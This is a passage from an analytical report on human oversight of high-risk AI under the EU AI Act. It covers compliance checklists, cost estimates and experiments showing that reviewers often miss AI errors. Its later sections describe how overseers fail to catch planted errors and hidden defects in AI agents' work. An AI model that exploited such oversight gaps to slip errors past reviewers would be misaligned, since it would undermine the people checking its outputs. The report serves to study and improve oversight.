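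Some providers won't be able to answer every question. The maker of a general-purpose model must keep documentation for the authorities but has to share only part of it with companies that build on the model. If the ranking tool runs on a closed model, the software company may not know why a score came out low, and its explanations may be unreliable. With the question list, the buyer at least finds this out before the sale.

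*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) matches the Act's requirements with ways of verifying them, for regulators and auditors as well as developers. It classifies each method as a control, which checks procedures and documents, or a test, which measures how a system behaves. All seven of its methods for human oversight are controls, while five of its seven methods for technical robustness are tests.

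One of these controls is to "confirm that a human operator can take control" of the system at any time. An auditor could do that in a minute at the software company's office without learning whether a recruiter notices when she ought to take control. Three of the other controls concern users' consent, preferences and opt-outs, which Article 14 doesn't require. None of the seven mentions automation bias, although Article 14 does. The researchers call their mapping neither prescriptive nor exhaustive, but a hurried compliance team may well treat it as a complete list of requirements.

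VDE, which also sells consulting on the subject, published a much shorter guide for providers and deployers in February 2026. The guide mostly restates the law as a list of abilities, and it still refers to Part 1 of the draft oversight standard, which is now Part 3. It rightly tells providers to verify their oversight measures as part of risk management, but suggests no method. It also tells them to "ensure overseers have proper skills and authority". Recital 73 mentions these qualities in connection with oversight measures, but deployers choose the overseers, so a provider that copied this line into its checklist would have to vouch for people its customers selected.

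*Mandatory Review Workflow*, the most concrete of the four, is an unsigned vendor template, apparently from Standard Intelligence, which publishes compliance documentation. It requires the provider to block every route by which an output could take effect without human review, and to have security testers look for ways around the block. The screen shows the reviewer the case before the recommendation, makes her wait before accepting it, and displays the system's confidence. The software also mixes in "calibration cases" with known answers and records whether she agrees with the system when it is wrong.

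Calibration cases come closer to measuring a detection rate than anything in the other three lists. But the template's required documents for this control include a schedule for inserting the cases and a specification of the data, but not the reviewers' results. A company could file both documents without calculating how many errors its reviewers missed. The template also attributes every such missed error to automation bias, though a recruiter might agree with a wrong score because she has never seen a Polish forklift certificate, and warning her about bias won't solve that.

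The template's time limits are cruder. Reviewers must wait between 15 and 60 seconds, depending on the complexity of the case, and the software flags those who regularly take less than 60. The chain's two recruiters, who have 45 seconds per case, would meet a 15-second minimum but still be flagged. The flags might usefully reveal how little time their employer gives them, but a timer cannot distinguish a recruiter who is reading the case from one who is waiting for the button to become active.

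The template also presents human review of every output as a requirement of Article 14. The article probably doesn't require this, though it is a sensible design for the ranking tool.

### What the usual evidence would miss

For the five abilities in Article 14(4), a compliance team working from lists like these might end up with the following items.

| Ability | Typical checklist item | Evidence | Failure it would not reveal |
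|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor the system | Overseers have received training and the instructions | Training record | The recruiter cannot name a group of applicants whom the tool ranks too low |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Overseers know about the risk of over-reliance | Policy, training slide, screenshot of a warning | She knows about the bias and still confirms wrong scores |
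| (c) Interpret the output | The system explains its scores | Sample explanation | She reads a score of 62 as a 62% chance of success, or the explanation gives the wrong cause |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output | Overseers can change any result | Screenshot of the button, override log | Each change takes three minutes and annoys her manager, so she makes very few |
| (e) Intervene or stop the system | The system has a stop function | Screenshot of the stop button, written procedure | Rejections already in the queue still go out |

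Some of the evidence in the table is stronger than the rest. A log can prove that somebody pressed a button, whereas a screenshot proves only that the button existed when the screenshot was taken. To test the stop button, the company could hold a drill in which a recruiter halts the tool and a colleague counts the messages that still go out. The drill would reveal the failure in the last row, and its record would take up no more space in the file than the screenshot.

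### Four convenient readings

A list of this kind makes it easy to mistake the evidence for the thing it is supposed to prove.

Naming a reviewer meets only part of Article 26(2), though compliance teams may treat it as sufficient. Deployers must assign oversight to natural persons, so a deployer that assigns no one is in breach. But those people must also have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A payroll assistant chosen for having a few spare hours may lack them.

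**Compliance teams treat a training certificate as proof of competence.** The certificate is reasonable evidence of training, but Article 26(2) lists competence separately, which would be redundant if completing a course were enough. To show competence, an employer needs to record what the recruiter could do before the course, such as judge a CV for a warehouse job, and what she can do after it.

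**An override button counts as the ability to override.** This claim is more defensible for the software company, as the provider, because Article 14(4)(d) covers how the provider supplies the system, and the company can't control how the chain treats recruiters who use the button. The button still has to work "in any particular situation", so one that only lets recruiters correct spelling mistakes in a CV would not qualify. For the chain, the button is very weak evidence of compliance, because Article 26 also requires recruiters to have the authority to use it.

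An AI tool may not even have an override control. In a doctoral thesis, *Designing for Ethical AI*, Narayanan (2025) tested eight tools that build machine-learning models automatically, using hiring data. Most did not let users override fairness decisions or adjust fairness settings in a meaningful way, a gap that a yes/no checklist item would have caught. However, these tools are not the screens that recruiters see, and Narayanan simulated inexperienced users instead of observing real ones.

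**A low override rate counts as accuracy.** Nothing in the Act supports this reading. Article 15 treats accuracy as a property of the system, which the provider has to measure and declare, and Article 14(4)(b) warns of automation bias. Some arithmetic shows how little the override rate reveals. Suppose two teams each review 1,000 recommendations and change 20 of them:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
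| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations that reviewers corrected | 18 | 15 |
| Sound recommendations that reviewers changed | 2 | 5 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 15% |

A manager who sees only the override rate would think the teams were doing equally well. *Mandatory Review Workflow* treats a consistently low rate as a possible sign of automation bias. That is a more useful starting point, but it would cast suspicion on Team A as well as Team B. Only someone who knows which recommendations were wrong can tell the two teams apart.

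### What companies report

A published template lists checks a company could make, but doesn't show whether any company makes them. Readiness surveys are meant to show what companies actually do, but their results depend heavily on who runs them and what they ask.

The software company Conga commissioned a September 2025 survey of 1,501 decision-makers in sales, legal and revenue. According to CFOtech UK, 89% of business leaders in the UK, 82% in Germany and 68% in France believed their organisations were ready for the AI Act. *Vision Compliance Releases 2026 EU AI Act Readiness Report*, a consultancy's press release in the National Law Review, reports that 78% of enterprises were unprepared. It also reports that 74% had no designated owner or governance body for AI compliance, and 61% had no process for producing technical documentation, including human oversight procedures.

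Both results could be true, because Conga's respondents rated their own organisations and Vision Compliance judged others. Each result also suits the company behind it, since Vision Compliance advises companies that are not ready, and Conga sells quoting and contracting systems, which its study identified as a growing source of risk. Neither headline figure helps much in judging human oversight.

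*Navigating the EU AI Act*, a survey by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, asked, "How is your organisation defined by the EU AI Act?" Of those who answered, 61% chose deployer, 14% chose provider and 25% were unsure. The firm believes even more have misunderstood their role, since a company that heavily adapts a tool can become its provider. That is plausible, though the survey didn't test it. A company unsure of its role doesn't know whether to base its checklist on Article 14 or Article 26.

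Organisations that sign the European Commission's AI Pact pledge to act on parts of the AI Act before they have to. After the first year, the Commission had received 105 reports from signatories, and more than half described extra voluntary measures "such as" reinforcing human oversight. It is unclear how many reinforced oversight, or whether they did so by hiring reviewers or only by rewriting a policy. Because signatories volunteered, they are also likely to be better prepared than other organisations.

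The European Commission surveyed the signatories again in September 2025 for its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) and received 44 responses, nearly half from organisations with more than 750 employees. Asked about the challenges they faced, 75% chose ambiguous requirements and a lack of guidance, and 52.5% chose delays to standards. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), which draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with 15 stakeholders, found that human oversight was a recurring concern. These answers explain why companies use templates but don't show how they use them.

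Bauer Group has published draft rules for deciding which AI products to sell under the Act, with a warning that they are unfinished. *Effort Assessment & Go/No-Go* lets minimal-risk systems go ahead automatically and requires a formal decision for high-risk systems that the company may assess itself. Under the draft, the company would not offer a system in the EU if it needs a third-party assessment or if its compliance effort exceeds 15% of its contribution margin (roughly revenue minus variable costs) over three years.

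There is less evidence on how plans have changed since the delay. In June, Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks were relieved. The delay matters to them because credit scoring is a high-risk use. In the Commission's 2025 consultation, NGOs had warned that slowing down would discourage companies from investing in compliance. It would take budgets and staffing plans to show whether the NGOs were right, because a bank that welcomes the extra 16 months could either use them to test its oversight or stop work until 2027.

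### What compliance costs

Cost estimates for a single high-risk system range from under €10,000 to €350,000, mainly because they count different things. The official figures come from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which the think tank CEPS wrote with two consultancies. According to DataGuidance, the study estimated the annual cost for an average AI product, including human oversight, at about €30,000, or 17% of the investment.

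The Centre for Data Innovation, another think tank, used the study to predict a total cost to Europe's economy of more than €30 billion. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) objected that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, assumed to be 10% of the total, and in full only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements. It also rejected a figure of €400,000 for a small business, which seemed to combine the study's top estimate for setting up a quality management system, €330,000, with €71,400 for a year's maintenance.

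The European Commission's own figures per system are lower. An annex to its *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) gives €6,000–7,000 for meeting the requirements, €3,000–7,500 for verifying compliance, and a recurring €5,000–8,000. The board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, had rejected a first draft of the assessment. It approved the second, but complained that the draft neither justified its cost levels nor gave their sources.

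Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, warn readers not to confuse the study with the impact assessment, because the Commission left out some categories of cost. One was the cost of a quality management system. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff say that most companies making AI systems already have one, so including it would be "misleading". That may be true of a medical device maker, but it is less likely to be true of a 30-person company with a hiring tool, which could face higher costs as a result.

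The recurring €5,000–8,000 matters most for human oversight because the explanatory memorandum to the Commission's 2021 proposal describes it as the yearly cost of the time users spend overseeing a system. At €40 an hour, the rate Commission officials used for another estimate in 2025, €8,000 pays for 200 hours. The retail chain needs 80 hours a day to review 1,200 recommendations at four minutes each, so the money would run out in the middle of the third day. The estimate is an average, and some systems need little attention, but a company that uses it as the budget for a busy hiring tool won't be able to pay people to read most of the applications.

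The European Commission's 2025 working document takes its total of €100–500 million a year for providers from the 2021 assessment, and adds 34% for the cost of complying without harmonised standards. The 34% comes from the survey of AI Pact signatories, in which 20% expected costs to rise by more than 80%, 13.33% expected a rise of 50–80%, and 26.67% expected 20–50%. The remaining 40% gave no figure.

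The Commission seems to have counted the last group, which gave no figure, as expecting no increase. The average is exactly 34% if that group is counted as zero, the top group as 80% and the other two at their midpoints. Without the last group, it would be about 57%. The percentages are possible only with 15 or 30 respondents, so at most 18 companies gave a figure. This is a weak basis for the Commission's estimate that the delay would save €68–204 million a year, though the estimate could be too high or too low.

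Private estimates are higher. Bauer Group expects a self-assessed system to take 268–536 hours of work, costing €32,000–64,000, plus €12,000–25,000 a year. The three-year total is €68,000–139,000, so under Bauer Group's 15% rule a product would need a contribution margin of at least about €450,000 to go ahead. Standard Intelligence, a vendor that benefits if compliance looks difficult, puts the first year at €350,000 for a small organisation with one high-risk system, including staff, tools, infrastructure and outside advice.

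The estimate of €23,850–40,400 per system in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) is best left out of a budget for now. Mills attributes it to the Commission without naming a document, and it matches nothing in the 2021 annex. Mills also limits it to systems that existing product-safety and quality-management rules cover, so it would not apply to the ranking tool even if the source were found.

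### "Humanwashing" and the case for checklists

Critics think much of this work produces oversight in name only. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing. They argue that the phrase reassures people but doesn't specify what the human sees, when she can step in, or whether stepping in makes any difference. They also cite public policy researcher Ben Green, who argues that oversight policies can legitimise flawed algorithms and let agencies avoid responsibility for the resulting harm.

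As part of their argument, they trace the word "loop" to early work by Sheridan and colleagues on remotely operated machines, where sensors send information to a person, who sends commands back to the machine. A hiring decision has no such return path. Buscemi and colleagues also cite Sheridan, for their checks on manual override and supervision. Taking control of a warehouse robot means steering it, but it is much less clear how a recruiter would take control of a ranked list that they have already half accepted.

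Wilson and colleagues also point out that companies have a reason to exaggerate the human's role if the law regulates decisions less strictly when a human is involved. Article 22 of the GDPR creates this incentive, though the judges in the Uber case didn't simply accept the company's claim of human involvement. The AI Act creates less of one, because under the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a reviewer doesn't take a hiring tool out of the high-risk category.

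*Humanwashing* makes an argument about language and has no data on how many companies do this. It outlines plans for surveys and workplace studies of how often people override AI and how they understand their role, evidence that the readiness surveys lack. Not every checklist is humanwashing. A company that records "recruiters completed a two-hour course" has made a true and modest statement, which becomes humanwashing when a sales brochure presents it as "expert human oversight of every decision".

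The strongest argument for checklists is that other people can verify them. Two inspectors will agree on whether a training record exists, but they may disagree about whether the recruiter is competent. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* adds that checklists reduce legal uncertainty and help lawyers and engineers work together. A lawyer may not know that explanations can misrepresent how a model reached its output, and an engineer may not know that Article 14 mentions automation bias.

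Checklists also catch omissions, which seem to be common. If Vision Compliance's figures are roughly right, many companies have nobody in charge of AI compliance and no process for documenting oversight. For them, an item as simple as "who can stop the system?" would be a real improvement. The item doesn't measure detection rates, but that matters only once somebody has the job.

The argument from cost is less convincing, because a company that can afford to complete a long checklist can probably also afford a small trial. If each of the 488 questions in the recruitment toolkit takes half an hour to answer with evidence, the list takes 244 hours. Having ten recruiters read 400 applications each, at two minutes per application, to see how many planted errors they catch takes about 133 hours, plus preparation. A short list costs little, though, and a small company may be unable to afford anything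 else.

A compliance team can put a test of whether overseers catch the tool's errors on its checklist. The item "Have overseers received training?" could become "Of 20 applications that the tool was known to have ranked wrongly, how many did each recruiter catch, and on what date?" An inspector can check the answer as easily as a training certificate, and a recruiter who approves everything in four seconds would fail the test.

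## What experiments show about people checking AI decisions

Researchers have run many experiments, mostly in medicine and hiring, that bear on how many errors recruiters will catch when a software company tests them on applications with known errors. In many of these experiments, people follow a good deal of wrong advice, and experience reduces the problem without removing it. But the results vary widely, and few researchers have watched staff do their own jobs with a tool they use every day.

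People who cite this research often confuse three questions: whether a person with an AI does better than the person alone, whether the two do better than the AI alone, and whether the person catches the AI's serious errors. Only the third comes close to testing Article 14's aim of preventing or minimising risks to people.

Suppose a recruiter judges 80 of 100 applications correctly by herself, the ranking tool judges 90 correctly, and she judges 88 correctly when she uses the tool. Comparing her 88 with either of the other scores doesn't show her detection rate, the share of the tool's errors that she caught. She may have corrected four of the tool's ten errors and changed six correct results to wrong ones, which is a detection rate of 40%. Or she may have corrected nine and changed eleven correct results to wrong ones, which is a rate of 90%. It also matters which errors she caught, since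 one may have been an unlawful rejection while the rest only moved someone from 9th place to 12th.

### Biased advice in hiring and lending

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to test whether human oversight prevents discrimination. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment. A 2024 conference paper by the same researchers, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes the set-up more fully.

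Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers in a timed task and decided how much of a small loan to repay. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

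Despite the warning, the professionals given the generic AI followed it as readily as the others followed the fair one. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also shifted choices against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce people's existing nationality bias.

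EU Policy Lab (2025), the JRC team behind the study, concludes that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination". The professionals hardly followed the AI's recommendations. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, slightly more often than chance. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice. A biased tool can apparently make outcomes discriminatory even if its users ignore much of what it recommends, because its small effects on their decisions all go in the same direction.

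The professionals in this experiment did not stop the unfairness. They also earned no more with an AI than without one, and most would have earned significantly more by always following it.

The experiment differed greatly from real hiring. The professionals saw only six facts about each applicant, such as age, income and an interview score. They earned only about €4 to €6 on average, and they could not read a CV, ask a question or switch the AI off. Employers may learn more about their own staff from the follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, who put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A retail chain that only tells its recruiter to "use her judgement" does not give her that guidance.

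People followed the AI far more closely in a US experiment. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave 528 people from an online research platform four minutes to choose three of five candidates for a job. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified. For high-status jobs, participants without AI advice chose a mostly white shortlist about half the time. They did so 90% of the time when the AI recommended only the white candidates, and 9% when it recommended only the Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates.

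The researchers also tested a milder bias, which they had measured in three real language models. With this bias, the AI favoured white candidates for high-status jobs about 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time. Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference. Some participants thought the recommendations were poor, but the most biased recommendations still swayed them.

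These participants had much less reason than the JRC's professionals to resist the advice. The candidates were equally good, so following the AI didn't mean choosing a worse one, and a shortlist with two white candidates was easy to defend on any single screen. Each participant also saw each kind of bias only once, so they had no chance to notice a pattern. The experiment is therefore better evidence that reviewing cases one at a time misses this sort of unfairness than that reviewers are careless. Some participants were careless, however, and picked the unqualified candidate in 15% of trials. The researchers removed those trials from the analysis, but an employer can't remove inattentive reviewers as easily.

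Professional recruiters may not be much more independent. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research in which even experienced recruiters who were sceptical of AI tended to accept its advice when it was inconsistent. In public administration, Gaudeul and colleagues cite two 2023 studies, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc and by Selten and colleagues, as evidence that people rely on AI selectively, when it supports what they already believe. An official who does this would let through errors that match her prejudices.

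### Planted errors in medicine

In medical experiments, researchers know the correct diagnosis and can have the AI suggest a wrong one, so they can measure how often people catch the error. This is harder in hiring experiments, which rarely have an agreed right answer.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from summer 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors were given only sound recommendations, but for the others the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

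The doctors offered flawed advice scored 73.3% for their reasoning, against 84.9% for the rest, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, it averaged about 28 points in those cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read wrong advice was probably larger.

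The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study with 223 health professionals that did make that comparison. Correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, but wrong support pushed their accuracy well below the baseline. A tool can therefore help its users on average and still cause errors they would not have made alone.

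Experience gives some protection. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build up trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results:

| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
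|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column is close to a detection rate for the tool's errors. The most experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but still got fewer than half of these mammograms right. The two groups would have done nearly equally well with a tool that never erred, so an employer that looks only at ordinary results might miss the value of experience.

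A smaller simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also found that a higher level of training protected doctors against automation bias. Only 20 residents took part, and they read descriptions of breast scans instead of the images, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Automation bias explains only some of the mistakes people make. Bauer cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

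*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 relevant studies from across medicine, found by screening 5,850 articles. AI tools sometimes improved clinicians' decisions and sometimes did not, and it was not always clear why.

### Green's critique and the work since

Doubts about human oversight predate the AI Act. According to *Humanwashing*, by Wilson and colleagues, Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that no empirical evidence showed an improvement.

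Walter (2023) applied a similar criticism to the draft AI Act, and proposed using human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. Walter also claimed that the Act gave no consideration to human error, overlooking its reference to automation bias. The argument for requiring proof is stronger. The final Act doesn't explicitly require it, although the duty to test systems under Article 9 arguably amounts to the same thing.

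In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results of more than a hundred experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the stronger of the two, person or AI, working alone. Compared with the stronger of the two, the combination did worse on decision tasks and better on creation tasks. Combining them lowered performance when the AI was stronger and raised it when the person was.

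The conclusion in *Humanwashing* that better models may lead to poorer outcomes doesn't follow from the meta-analysis, which compared each pair with its stronger member, a standard that rises as the model improves. If the ranking tool improves from 90 correct results to 98, and the recruiter's results with it improve from 88 to 95, the gap between them grows from 2 to 3 even though applicants get better decisions.

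The same gap appeared in a well-known medical trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Fifty doctors diagnosed written cases, and half of the doctors could use GPT-4 while the rest had only conventional resources. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so access to a good model was evidently not enough to make doctors use it well.

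Neither result settles whether oversight meets Article 14. An average counts a missed cancer the same as a slightly incomplete list of symptoms, unless the researchers score them differently. More recent trials are more useful for this question because they deliberately include serious errors, and a few have begun to test remedies.

### What helps reviewers catch errors

The most encouraging remedy is a warning about the particular case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained serious planted errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, along with an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher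 than the others, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. Because they saw both kinds of information, it is unclear how much each contributed.

The light came from the average rating of three other language models, so it can warn of an error only if those models don't make the same one. It may catch a planted misdiagnosis, but relying on it is riskier in hiring, because the three language models that Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested all showed racial bias. A panel of such models might well show a green light for a discriminatory ranking.

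Romeo and Conti's *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025) reviewed 35 studies and found that explanations of an AI system's output may make the system more acceptable to users but often do too little to improve their accuracy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that explanations can even increase trust in wrong recommendations. In the JRC experiment, the screen showed how each characteristic affected the grade, so the professionals could see applicants gaining points for being male, but they evidently did not correct for this enough. Romeo and Conti see more promise in designs that make users verify the output, because putting more effort into checking has reduced complacency.

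Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer follows the same logic. A recruiter who has already rated an application has something to compare the score with. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists delaying the AI's output among the remedies researchers have proposed. None of the trials described above tested this step, so an employer that builds its oversight around it should check that it works for its own recruiters.

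The effect of workload is better documented. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that mental load makes automation bias worse, whether people do one task or several. That finding makes it harder for the retail chain to defend spending 45 seconds on each application, although the review does not give a minimum time.

The size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The effect of accountability is hard to predict. A recruiter who has to answer for every wrong decision may check more carefully, but probably not if she is blamed only when she overrides the AI.

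The professionals in the JRC's interviews complained that they got no feedback. Feedback seems an obvious remedy, though practice alone may not be enough. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Feedback is also hard for recruiters to get, because they almost never find out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

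All 44 doctors in the Pakistan trial had taken a 20-hour training course, yet the 22 who received flawed advice still did markedly worse than the rest. They might have done even worse without the course, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. In the US hiring experiment, some participants took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before choosing candidates. The researchers report that this raised the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype by 13%, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant, so the figure is not a sound reason for a company to buy such a test.

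Choosing different overseers might also help. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of people who review AI suggestions, found that reviewers' attitudes towards AI predicted their success better than demographic factors did. This is a reason to test how candidates handle wrong output before appointing them, instead of relying on their job titles.

### How far the results carry over to trained staff

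Many participants in these experiments had little reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's online task marketplace, who earn more by finishing quickly, for tasks such as predicting whether an offender would reoffend. The four studies that found no bias all gave experts a task that fitted their work. Some experts did show automation bias on realistic tasks, but the evidence for it was much weaker.

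This is a good reason not to apply the 90% figure from the US hiring experiment to professional recruiters. It gives less reason to expect experts in general to resist wrong advice, because wrong AI advice badly misled radiologists rating mammograms, a task from their own profession. However, the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers, and the researchers had deliberately made the AI look reliable at first.

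Laboratory conditions can also make oversight look better than it is. The doctors who received flawed advice got it in half their cases, and the radiologists got it for 12 of the last 40 mammograms, far more often than a company would tolerate in a product. People who see errors that often may become suspicious. The experiments were also short, while a recruiter may use the same tool every day for years.

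Oversight sometimes works in practice. The researchers in The Parliament Magazine mention child welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice, and drivers who took over when their autonomous cars were getting into danger. A driver can see the road, and a child welfare expert may know things about a family that the algorithm doesn't, but the recruiter has this advantage only if she opens the application.

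There is still little evidence from ordinary workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most of the literature as either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks with proxy measures, and reports a "disconnect between the research and practice". A provider can use the experiments to decide which failures to look for, but it would have little basis for citing a detection rate measured among radiologists in the technical file of a hiring tool.

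### When errors become rare and hard to see

As models improve, overseers have fewer errors to find. Each of the retail chain's two recruiters reviews 600 recommendations a day. At a 10% error rate, each sees 60 errors a day, but at 0.1%, each sees about three in a five-day week. If a recruiter catches all of those but also wrongly changes 1% of the correct recommendations, she adds about 30 errors a week and makes the results less accurate overall.

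In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes this pattern in teams using highly reliable systems and predicts that the gap between their potential and actual performance will grow. But the recruiter's work may still be worthwhile. If the three errors were unlawful rejections and the 30 changes only swapped similar candidates, she has reduced the risk Article 14 addresses. Whether a person improves on the AI's average accuracy is therefore a poor test of oversight, and it becomes less useful as the AI improves.

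Long reliance on a good tool may also weaken the skills that an overseer needs. *AI in medicine* (Heudel et al., 2026), a scoping review of deskilling among doctors, warns that performance may drop when the AI is no longer available. It recommends monitoring doctors' competence and training them partly without AI. The retail chain could similarly have recruiters regularly judge a few applications without seeing the scores.

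The errors that remain may be harder to notice. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a hidden defect. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some made only generic checks, some never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and some misread the evidence they had. An alert to pay attention would not have been enough for the last group.

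*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch such errors by reviewing an agent's output, and need to supervise the agent while it works. But showing them every step isn't enough. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people who checked an agent's work. They missed small errors with large effects when given a long display of the agent's steps and summaries. The researchers then designed a screen that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were no more accurate.

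A recruiter could easily have the same experience with a ranking tool built on a language model. The tool may give a fluent and sensible reason for placing an applicant 250th, and nothing on her screen will look wrong. She has to open the application and know what a Polish certificate looks like to find the forklift certificate that the summary left out.

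## Testing whether an oversight arrangement works

To find out how many such applications its customers' recruiters would overlook, the software company has to give recruiters some of them and count how many they miss. Article 9 will arguably require this test before the tool goes on sale, but Article 26 does not explicitly require the retail chain to test its recruiters. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine argues for such a test of every high-risk AI application, and *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, a legal paper, calls for continuous assessment of whether human control works.

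### Checklists or experiments

The April 2025 paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* by three German researchers describes options ranging from checklists to empirical tests.

A checklist is quick to use, and the auditor needs no research training. But a system can pass even if its overseers reduce no risk. The list is also never complete, because someone can always add another item, such as overseers' skills or the length of their shifts. It is also unclear how often to repeat the check, or whether evidence of a failure should trigger a new one.

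In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice wrong outputs, step in when necessary and correct the outputs accurately. A company can also compare designs, for example by showing the score before or after the recruiter gives her own rating. These tests are expensive because the company needs people who can design and interpret user studies, and it may need several studies to reach a reliable conclusion. The results also may not hold in another workplace or after an update.

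The researchers suggest combining the two by running an empirical test when a checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. That trigger seems wrong, because a clear answer such as "yes, the recruiter has received training" doesn't show whether the oversight works. It makes more sense to use the checklist first to catch gaps like a missing override button, and then to run a test whenever a missed error could lead to somebody losing a job or a benefit.

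### What overseers need in order to succeed

A test shows how many errors people miss but not why. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework that helps explain the misses. The framework judges oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and distinguishes three levels of ambition. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes over when the system fails. The second is error detection, where the person identifies wrong outputs and decides whether to override them. The most demanding is synergy, where the person corrects errors but keeps sound outputs, so that person and system together can do better than either alone. Handover is of little use for the ranking tool, which can produce a bad ranking without any sign of failure.

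The framework has three preconditions for monitoring a system and two for intervening. The examples here apply them to an applicant with a Polish forklift certificate.

| Precondition | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The relevant information is available | The tool's summary leaves out the certificate |
| The overseer notices it | It is on page three of the CV, and she has 45 seconds |
| She interprets it correctly | She doesn't know that it qualifies him for the job |
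| She is able to act | She lacks the authority, the skill or the willingness to change the score |
| An intervention is feasible | The rejection has already gone out |

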